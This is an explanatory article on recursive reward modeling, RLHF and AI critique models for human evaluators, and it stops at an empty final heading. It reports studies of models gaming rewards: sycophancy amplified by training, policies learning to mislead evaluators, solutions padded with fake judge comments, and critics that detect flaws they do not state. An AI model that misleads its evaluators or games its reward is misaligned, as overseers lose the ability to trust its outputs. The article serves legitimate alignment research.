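# Recursive reward modeling and AI-assisted human evaluation

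## How models are trained on human judgment, and where that judgment fails

Recursive reward modeling is a proposal for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge well alone. People first train models on tasks they can judge, then use those models to help them judge, and so train, the next and more capable model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company DeepMind, set out the idea. Researchers have most often built and measured one part of it, a model that comments on the flaws in another model's output for a human evaluator. AI-assisted human evaluation is the broader name for arrangements of this kind.

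An Atari game has a score that measures a learning algorithm's progress, but software engineering and running a business have no such score, and the objective exists only in the intentions of the people who want the work done. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a score from human feedback and then training a system to maximize it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. For language models, the standard form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

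### One pass through the training

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model fills in George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. RLHF is one of several later training stages that turn such a model into an assistant that answers the question and stops.

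Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns a list of n empty lists. Developers draw two answers from the policy, the model in training. Answer A, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, builds n separate lists. Answer B, `[[]] * n`, is shorter but wrong because it makes n references to the same list, so an item added to one appears in all. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), uses this bug as an example. An evaluator reads both answers and marks the better one. The method relies on answers being easier to judge than to write.

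From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. They adjust it until its numbers predict the evaluators' choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting uses the same formula to infer scores from evaluators' choices, so if 73% of evaluators choose A, the two scores end up about one point apart.

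Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People do not read these answers one by one, which keeps the cost bearable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual goal as

maximize: average r − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting policy)

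where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away and hence more pressure towards high scores.

### How a missed flaw becomes a habit

Answers A and B both print a row of empty lists. An evaluator who runs both will see no difference in the output, and may well prefer the shorter one. If 60% of evaluators choose B, the reward model learns to score B about 0.41 higher than A, which accurately reflects their choices.

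The policy that best meets the goal above takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(β·r), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting policy wrote B 20% of the time, the new policy writes B 27% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 5, and 94% with β at 10. The model can therefore end up writing B almost every time, even though the evaluators leaned only mildly toward B and none of them held that it was almost always better.

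Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that optimization makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait have a higher average exponential weight, exp(β·r), than answers without it. The size of the shift also depends on the starting policy, because there is little to amplify if that policy almost never produces the trait.

Researchers tested whether reward models favour sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each question that included a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic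 on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction did. Optimizing for a reward model's scores therefore does not in itself make answers less truthful.

Some of this tendency toward flattery does seem to come from people. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews experiments in which 2,405 participants gave higher preference and trust ratings to assistants that validated them. The problem has also reached a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

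But human preferences are not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. Every model tested straight after pretraining shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user merely objects was largely absent at that stage but present at every later one, including the stage where models had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences.

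Reward hacking is when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the scoring rather than by doing the task better. These errors can enter at two points, including when a reward model is trained to copy human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated this source of error by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human, so that its score was correct by definition. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized policies against those models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When the method was to draw n answers and keep the one the smaller model scored highest, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence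 and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = a/(2b). Training the smaller models on more comparisons, or making them larger, generally gave better gold scores.

In the Python example, the error starts earlier, with the evaluators. The reward model copies their judgments perfectly, but those judgments are wrong, so more comparisons from the same people would only record the mistake more precisely. The proof by Shapira and colleagues shows that the amplification occurs even with unlimited preference data. Correcting this kind of error requires better judgment.

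### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained this way fools people, not just the reward model. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of that size wrote programs for algorithmic puzzles. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had the passage and three minutes per answer. The 10 student programmers who evaluated the code had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

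Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against either of two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena and the other to human judgments of the reading task. They had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

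| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

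Correctness barely changed. For the first row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, gives the change as −1.8 points. The evaluators spent as much time as before, and slightly more on programs, so they had not reduced their effort, but the outputs had changed. The trained reading model invented authoritative-looking statistics and quotations, and it argued consistently where the earlier version had contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators shifted from reading the code to testing it. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

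These figures need a large correction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the passage. The policy therefore could not learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward models could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the shortened passages alone do not explain the original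 result.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and repeated none of the human evaluations. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since hurried evaluators do not read whole documents either. That is a fair description of some evaluation, but the original study had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the claim that standard training produces this effect by default has lost most of its support. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the incentive itself, and say it has led production systems to mislead people, through feedback from users rather than from paid annotators.

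A more recent experiment shows reward hacking without that defect, though the evaluator was a model rather than a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker Gemini model, which could see the whole problem, judged each solution. Reward rose throughout training, but the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate and the share of correct answers began to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or another participant. This would probably not fool a person, but the conditions that produced it, a policy stronger than its judge and a reward for the judge's approval, would also hold when people evaluate models more capable than themselves.

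### Helping the evaluator or replacing the evaluator

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot evaluate well unaided. In one family of these methods, assisted evaluation, a second model (the assistant) helps the evaluator, for example by writing a critique that points to a specific flaw. In the Python example, the critique would note that `[[]] * n` repeats a single list. The evaluator could add an item to one sublist, watch it appear in the others, and then choose answer A. The reward model's data would still record the evaluator's own preference, but that preference would be better informed.

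McAleese and colleagues ran a critic, a model trained to write critiques, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of those cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Second evaluators without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Even so, unaided evaluators had rated many flawed answers in the training data "flawless".

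The alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is to let a model make the choice, as Kenton and colleagues did. This is cheap, but any systematic error in the model's judgments passes into the reward, and model judges have errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and language models judged pairs of answers in which one was more sycophantic. The models preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

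A person working with an assistant can check for mistakes, but can also be persuaded to accept them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates in which one side used rhetoric designed to exploit known biases. Overall, the judgments shifted towards that side.

Some experiments combine the two arrangements. In another part of their study, Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the weaker model judged it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every case simply by writing more. The critic assisted a model that had already replaced the human evaluator, so the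 gain shows that criticism can help a weak model judge solutions, but not how much it helps a person.

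## The recursive reward modeling proposal

A critic that helps someone judge another model's answer extends human judgment by one step. Leike and colleagues proposed repeating that step, so that each model people train helps them train the next. They had in mind tasks that people can't evaluate without help. Machine code is too technical for most people to read, a corporate network is too complex, and a new gene released into an ecosystem may have effects that appear only much later.

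### Training each agent with the help of the last

Leike and colleagues call the models agents because their proposal covers systems that act in an environment as well as systems that write text. The first agent, A1, learns by ordinary reward modeling from people's unaided judgments. While the second agent, A2, trains, people judge its behaviour with A1's help, and a new reward model learns from those judgments. In general, agent A(k−1) assists the evaluator while agent A(k) trains. The assistant might summarize large amounts of data, solve a sub-problem the evaluator split off, or interpret A(k)'s internal workings.

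A(k−1) helps a person evaluate A(k); it is not a smaller model doing the same job. The method works only if helping with the evaluation is a simpler and narrower job than A(k)'s, so that the assistant is easier to evaluate than the agent. If the assistant is still too hard for an unaided person to evaluate, another assistant can help one level further down. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) accordingly described the aim as supervising agents on hard tasks, where others speak of supervising agents smarter than people.

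In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips. The agent produces a plan too complicated for even a chip expert to understand. But the expert knows what matters in a chip, such as how many operations it performs per second and how hot it gets, and assigns a helper agent to each criterion. One helper writes a document on the chip's thermal properties. If that document is also hard to judge, the expert lists what would make it good and assigns more helpers, repeating this until a person can judge every remaining task directly.

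Training starts with the agents at the bottom of the tree, which learn from direct human feedback and then help train the level above. Running the whole tree of people and helpers on every chip design would take too many resources, so at the end a single reward model learns to predict the tree's overall evaluation, and the chip-designing agent trains on its predictions.

Leike and colleagues describe this sequence because it is easy to follow, but they suspect that training all the agents together would work better in practice. If an assistant finished training earlier, A(k) might produce outputs unlike any the assistant had learned to assess. Leike described a similar failure with a single agent and a reward model that had stopped learning. In the Atari game Hero, players earn points for shooting spiders. The agent stood close to a spider, began to fire and then turned away so the shot missed.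 The reward model scored this as an imminent hit, so the agent kept doing it. A person who keeps giving feedback during training can notice this and correct the reward model.

### The two assumptions

The proposal depends on two assumptions that Leike and colleagues state explicitly. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning models have already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples.

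The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a video shows one. If this holds, people can train a model to do something they cannot do themselves. The recursion also depends on this assumption, which is the reason to expect that helping to evaluate a chip will be easier than designing one.

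Leike and colleagues note that evaluation may not be easier than generation for yes-or-no questions. The answer is only one word, so checking it can take as much work as finding it. Someone who is told that a long contract contains no harmful clause has to read the contract to be sure. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because evaluators misjudged many answers that came with arguments, even before RLHF. But because the passages were shortened, many of those arguments gave a careful reader little help in judging the answers.

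In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) offered evidence for the second assumption from academic reviewing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and two committees can also agree on a mistake. Leike called the process noisy and claimed only that it supports the assumption for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

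He also listed cases where the assumption fails. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. A more worrying case for AI training is work designed to deceive the evaluator. If a program may contain a deliberately hidden flaw and is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

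### Judging a novel in parts

The main worked example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Asking a person to read every draft would be slow and expensive, so assistants summarize the plot and the characters' development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues note that each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than the novel, and that most educated people could do them.

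The assistants also learn by reward modeling. To train the plot assistant, for example, an evaluator compares two plot summaries of the same draft. The evaluator may need help with this comparison too, because someone who has not read the draft cannot tell whether a summary has left out a subplot. A lower-level assistant could summarize single chapters, which a person can check against the text. OpenAI later trained a model to summarize whole books in a similar way, by building on summaries of shorter passages. Once the assistants are good enough, the evaluator can compare two drafts by reading the assistants' reports, and that choice becomes training data for the novelist's reward model.

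None of the four assistants checks whether the story is original. A draft that copied an obscure novel and changed the names could have a coherent plot, clean spelling, well-developed characters and fluent prose. Leike and colleagues say that the decomposition of the evaluation must be exhaustive, because the new agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If copied plots earn better marks for coherence than invented ones, training will make copying more common, even though nobody rewarded copying itself.

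As a remedy, they suggest having one agent propose the decomposition and another name aspects it omits. For the novel, the second agent might suggest a comparison with published books. An evaluator who had not thought of that could still see at once why it matters. They also mention judging a decomposition by its results in the real world. But if both agents overlook an aspect, the evaluator's list will still look complete.

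When an interviewer asked whether anyone could keep breaking evaluations down as tasks grew harder, Leike said he expected human experts to break them down by hand. He thought this might cover many tasks with three to five levels of recursion. Beyond that, people would no longer know how to divide the evaluation, and agents would have to propose the divisions, which he called "very, very far future stuff".

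### The analogy with logic

Leike and colleagues use an analogy with logic to argue that adding levels widens the range of tasks people can supervise. They took it from a 2018 proposal for debate, a method in which two models argue before a human judge. Let φ(x) mean that the evaluator approves of behaviour x. Ordinary reward modeling then resembles the statement

∃x φ(x)

which reads "there is an x that the evaluator approves of". The agent looks for x, and the evaluator only has to check it. Many puzzles have this form. With known algorithms it can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of them in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's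 size.

With one level of assistance, the statement becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that, for every y, the evaluator approves". Leike explained the second formula to a puzzled reader in the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a forum post that announced the proposal. One agent proposes a plan x, and another proposes the plan's largest weakness, y. The person decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. The planner succeeds if the plan passes, and the critic succeeds if it fails.

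The Python example from the previous section fits this pattern. Let x be a function that should return n separate empty lists, and let y be a test of it. The faulty version, `[[]] * n`, passes a test that only prints the result but fails one that adds an item to a single list. An evaluator cannot run every possible test but can judge the one the critic picks. If the critic finds a failing test whenever one exists, a function that passes the critic's test would pass every test. Each further level of recursion adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every".

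Leike and colleagues conclude that the assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing is supported by the P ≠ NP conjecture. Computer scientists widely believe this conjecture, which means that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. Leike and colleagues also conclude that recursive reward modeling might cover a very general range of tasks, because mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers (the symbols ∃ and ∀).

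Both conclusions describe ideal conditions, and the second needs agents that find the best possible move at every level. In the same comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that finding the best action for an arbitrary reward function is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, and that the difficulty rises by a level when the reward function can call on a solver for NP problems. But he called the analogy "loose" because real training does not find the optimal action each time. In the Python case, if the critic misses the failing test, the evaluator sees the same clean result that a correct function would give.

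The first conclusion concerns the worst case. A complexity class describes how the time needed for the hardest instances grows with problem size, assuming a checker that never errs. Human evaluators judge particular programs of moderate size in minutes, and they can make systematic errors. Even if P ≠ NP, people could find it harder to spot a security hole in a 200-line program than to write a safe program themselves. Experiments are needed to measure how much a critic helps human evaluators in practice.

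### The relation to iterated amplification

In the comments under Vika's announcement, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he was not entirely sure, and that he and his co-authors had understood Christiano's method, iterated amplification, as something quite different, which they ended up calling "imitating expert reasoning".

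Leike and colleagues illustrate that method with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might break it into smaller questions about Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. A model learns to copy this reasoning by calling itself to answer the smaller questions and then combining the answers. A further model can learn to predict the final answer without the intermediate steps. In this method people show the model how to divide up the task, whereas in recursive reward modeling they divide up only the evaluation and the agent may do the task in any way.

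Christiano answered with a broader definition. Amplification is any procedure that makes an agent more capable, most often by splitting a task and giving the pieces to the agent separately. Distillation then trains a new, efficient agent from the stronger but slower result, and the two steps alternate. Under this definition, recursive reward modeling is a form of iterated amplification. Leike's 2022 essay later described the AI assistant's help as the amplification and RLHF as the distillation. Christiano also said that, as he understood it, Leike and colleagues had reached the idea mostly independently. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether "iterated amplification" refers to a family of methods or only to the one that imitates experts.

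Under the broader definition, the method's safety depends on both steps preserving alignment. Christiano hoped they would, provided that the amplified overseer is smart enough relative to the agent it trains. He expected at least one of the two steps to contain almost all of the difficulty. Leike and colleagues make a parallel argument by mathematical induction, in which a well-aligned A1 makes A2 well aligned, A2 does the same for A3, and so on. The argument holds only if errors do not build up from level to level, which they leave as an open question.

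The narrower definition matters when people weigh objections. Leike points out in his essay that critics often target the version that imitates experts. That version gains nothing from evaluation being easier than production, so their objections may not apply to recursive reward modeling. However, Leike and colleagues say that the imitation version aims at more interpretable and trustworthy agents, because the reasoning follows steps that an expert laid out. Recursive reward modeling requires people to judge only outcomes. They may also give feedback on how the agent reached an outcome, but that is hard when they cannot interpret its internal workings.

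### Early doubts

Leike discussed several weaknesses of the proposal in the Future of Life Institute interview, when he described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage". Even a perfect reward model does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent may fail to learn what the model rewards, a problem Leike and colleagues had called the reward-result gap. Training might also produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that pursues its own internal goal, which can agree with the reward during training and diverge from it later. Leike considered this an open question and wanted to see a demonstration. His 2022 essay proposed continuing to evaluate models after release and retraining any that diverged. This would require people to evaluate behaviour reliably in new situations, which is the problem recursive reward modeling is meant to solve.

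Leike thought the method was probably unsuited to questions with few hard facts, likely including those in moral philosophy. Assistants could help someone judge whether a philosophy book is novel, interesting or in line with intuition. But progress in moral philosophy might require readers to change their values, and Leike did not know how anyone would judge whether the change was in the right direction. Every chain of assistants has to end in tasks that people can judge directly, and there may be no such tasks for evaluating a change in values.

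Wei Dai raised a different concern in the comments on the announcement. He argued that people judge well only in a limited range of circumstances, and that a very capable AI could change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgments no longer made sense. Leike called this "an obviously important problem" but said it was outside the scope of the proposal, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. Wei Dai replied that nobody can properly define that narrower problem without saying when the user's judgment becomes unreliable. His objection bears on the first assumption, since a model could learn a person's judgments perfectly and still learn something the person would not endorse on reflection.

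By 2022 Leike had a more modest goal for recursive reward modeling. He wrote that it would not scale indefinitely, but that it only had to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, which he hoped would produce better methods.

### How much of the recursion researchers have built

In 2019 the method was hard to test because a suitable task had to be too difficult for people to judge directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time. Leike considered chess with an amateur as the judge. An assistant could colour the squares under threat to help the amateur recognize checkmate. He doubted that the experiment would teach researchers much, because they could train the colouring and the chess playing separately and study the effect of occasional wrong labels without recursion.

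Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind, according to the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He later helped develop OpenAI's code critic. In their 2024 study, McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when a further step would be appropriate, or whether critiques could support the full method effectively.

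McAleese and colleagues' experiment also stopped before the end of that first step. They trained a critic, which corresponds to A1, and measured how well people found bugs with its help. They did not train a programming model, A2, on the assisted judgments, because comparing the resulting models would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that critics might instead introduce consistent new biases into the data. A further level would need an assistant that helps people judge the critiques. Such an assistant would be useful because, as they mention, contractors may struggle to verify a critique that makes obscure claims.

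More recent projects use related kinds of recursion. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a way to train critics of step-by-step solutions. A large language model comments on each step, then writes a deeper critique of its own comment. The second critique is meant to correct the brief, superficial comments that models tend to write, and the method does not involve helping a person judge them. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a single policy learns to divide a task, solve the parts and evaluate the results, and the experiments indicate that each of these skills needs its own training signal. The agent passes subtasks to copies of itself, so the recursion is mainly in the work, as in the pineapple example. The rewards come from programs, language-model judges and scoring rubrics.

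## Teaching a model to write critiques from human examples

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI built a model that writes critiques, the kind of first-level assistant that recursive reward modeling requires. They had contractors point out flaws in short summaries, then fine-tuned language models to imitate the contractors' comments.

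Each summary covered one topic within a passage, such as the setting of a story. The narrator of one story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does whatever needs doing himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom but omits that it is in a video game.

### Six tasks for one model

Saunders and colleagues split the work of judging and repairing an answer into separate tasks and trained a single model on all of them.

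| Task | Model receives | Model writes | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | A summary | The setting is a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | The above and an answer | Yes or no: does the answer have a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | The same | One flaw in the answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | The above and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
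| Conditional refinement | The same | An answer that deals with the critique | The kingdom is in the video game Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | Passage, question and answer | A better answer | A revision made without a critique |

They trained one model to write both answers and critiques, so that the critic would be as capable as the model that wrote the answers. The critic should then be able to recognize any flaw that the answering model could.

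The researchers trained the model with supervised learning and no reward model. A training example for the critic contained the passage, the question, the answer, the word "Yes" and a contractor's critique. The researchers trained the model to predict only the text that contractors had contributed, so it learned to write the comment about the video game and not the summary that omitted it.

Because a critique always follows "Yes" in this format, the model will criticize even a perfect answer. To estimate whether an answer has a flaw at all, the researchers used the probabilities the model gives to the two possible words:

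critiqueability score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.45 divided by their sum, or 0.75. A helpfulness score for critiques works the same way. One summary in the study used "principals" where it meant "principles". The critique that gave the right spelling scored 0.73, and a contractor marked it as helpful. Another critique, which advised adding an "l" to the word, scored 0.13, and the contractor rejected it. The score separated a true complaint from a false one in this case, but the true complaint was about spelling, not the substance of the summary, which covered a politician's views on human rights.

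### Three rounds of data

Saunders and colleagues collected the data in rounds because contractors could not critique a model's answers until there was a model to write them. In the first round, contractors wrote up to eight questions about each passage and answered them. They usually included one question about a topic the passage did not cover, for which the correct answer was empty.

The researchers trained a model on these answers. In the second round, the contractors listed the flaws in each of the model's answers, roughly from most to least serious, and often rewrote the answer to fix them one at a time. Each critique had to make a single specific point, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. In the third round, a newly trained model produced 8 to 16 critiques per answer, and the contractors marked the helpful ones.

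The summarization dataset has more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. Its training portion contains 15,277 critiques, 14,323 refinements, 31,279 judgments of whether an answer had a flaw and 41,724 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. The researchers also kept data from an earlier phase of the project, which added 19,194 critiques of other summaries and of answers to questions.

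An answer counted as flawless if the contractor listed no critique of it, or if it was the last version of an answer that a contractor had rewritten. So if a contractor didn't notice that the Minecraft summary left out the video game, the model would learn that the summary was sound. A model trained to imitate human critics learns to miss the flaws they miss, much as a reward model does.

### How self-criticism changed with scale

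Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing ability and had each one criticize its own answers. Contractors rated the larger models' self-critiques helpful more often, both across all answers and across only those in which the contractors had found a flaw themselves. This was despite the larger models' answers leaving less to criticize. Contractors found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's.

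The researchers also had the models criticize one another's answers. Larger models were better critics, and their own answers were harder to criticize, but the first effect outweighed the second. The best model's critiques were helpful much less often than people's, but more often than those from a general assistant built on the same pretrained model without the critique training.

The researchers saw no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental. The five models had different pretraining data, so they differed in more than size. The training set also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, though the researchers thought this had little effect. They did not know whether the trend would hold if models learned to write both answers and critiques through reinforcement learning.

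Saunders and colleagues also ran four synthetic tasks, in which a program could check both answers and critiques:

- **Addition.** The model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique corrects one digit. If the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
- **3-SAT.** The model picks true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. A critique names a clause that fails.
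- **Alphabetizing.** The model sorts a list of words. A critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order.
- **Reading questions.** The model answers several multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique names a wrong answer and gives the right one.

When the answers did contain errors, larger models were generally better at pointing them out, but the pattern was less consistent than for summaries.

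Newer models show a similar link between doing a task and criticizing it. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote university-level proofs and checked proofs that experts had graded. On 31 problems used for both tasks, the models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting invalid ones for the right reasons (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrote the best proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it checked.

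### Comparing writing, detecting and explaining

A model might recognize that an answer is flawed without being able to name the flaw. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had to compare a summary, a probability and a written comment on one scale. They did so by measuring how well each ability helps to choose between two answers from the same model:

- **Generation (G):** take one answer at random.
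- **Discrimination (D):** draw two answers and keep the one with the lower critiqueability score.
- **Critique (C):** draw two answers, have the model criticize each, and have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. Keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

One measure was how often people preferred the chosen answer to a random one from the same model. On this measure, G is 50% by definition. Even a perfect choice between two answers would score only 75%, because half the time the random answer is the chosen one, a tie that counts as half a win, and the other half the chosen answer wins (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1). For a choice among N answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

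Suppose one summary of the Minecraft story mentions the video game and the other doesn't. The critiqueability score might be 0.8 for the worse summary and 0.4 for the better one, so D picks the better one. C picks it only if the critique mentions the video game. If the critique is about the wording instead, the person sees two minor flaws and may keep the worse summary. If D won 60% of comparisons and C won 56%, the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be four percentage points. A positive gap means the model's yes-or-no judgment contains information about quality that its critiques do not convey.

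For the real summaries, D and C both did better than random choice, but D stayed ahead of C by a roughly constant margin as models grew. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved C, but apparently not enough to catch up with D. These comparisons depend on human ratings of the summaries, and raters can miss flaws.

On the synthetic tasks, the gap was positive for 3-SAT and negative for addition, alphabetizing and the reading questions. A negative gap is odd because it means the model explained errors better than it detected them. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the checking program caused it. In the addition task, a critic can guess that a certain digit is wrong, and the program will reject the guess if it is false. A wrong guess does little harm, whereas nothing checks the discriminator's judgment. They regard this as a real benefit of having a person check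 critiques, provided the person can tell true ones from false ones.

A positive gap does not prove that a model is leaving out flaws it could describe. Saunders and colleagues note that a discriminator might predict a flaw without finding one, because it has learned to associate a particular contractor's writing style with more mistakes. Similarly, people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular photo does not show a dog.

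### Why an unstated flaw matters

An evaluator who relies on a critic sees only what the critic writes. If the critic detects that the Minecraft summary omits the video game but comments only on its grammar, the evaluator may approve the summary. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the research, calls reducing this gap between what a critic detects and what it reports "an important priority". The team was especially concerned about models that might try to mislead their supervisors. An equally capable critic would be a strong defence against such a model only if it reported the flaws it detected.

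If the model's yes-or-no judgment is more accurate than its critiques, developers could skip the critiques and train the policy on that judgment directly. Saunders and colleagues respond with the example of a common but undiscovered security hole. People would label code with this hole as sound, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. But a critic might describe the hole well enough for a programmer to verify it and correct the label. This works only for flaws that a model can put into words and a person can understand. The researchers acknowledge that some flaws may not be like this, and that the gap between the model's judgments and its critiques could stay large despite much effort.

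### Whether newer models state the flaws they detect

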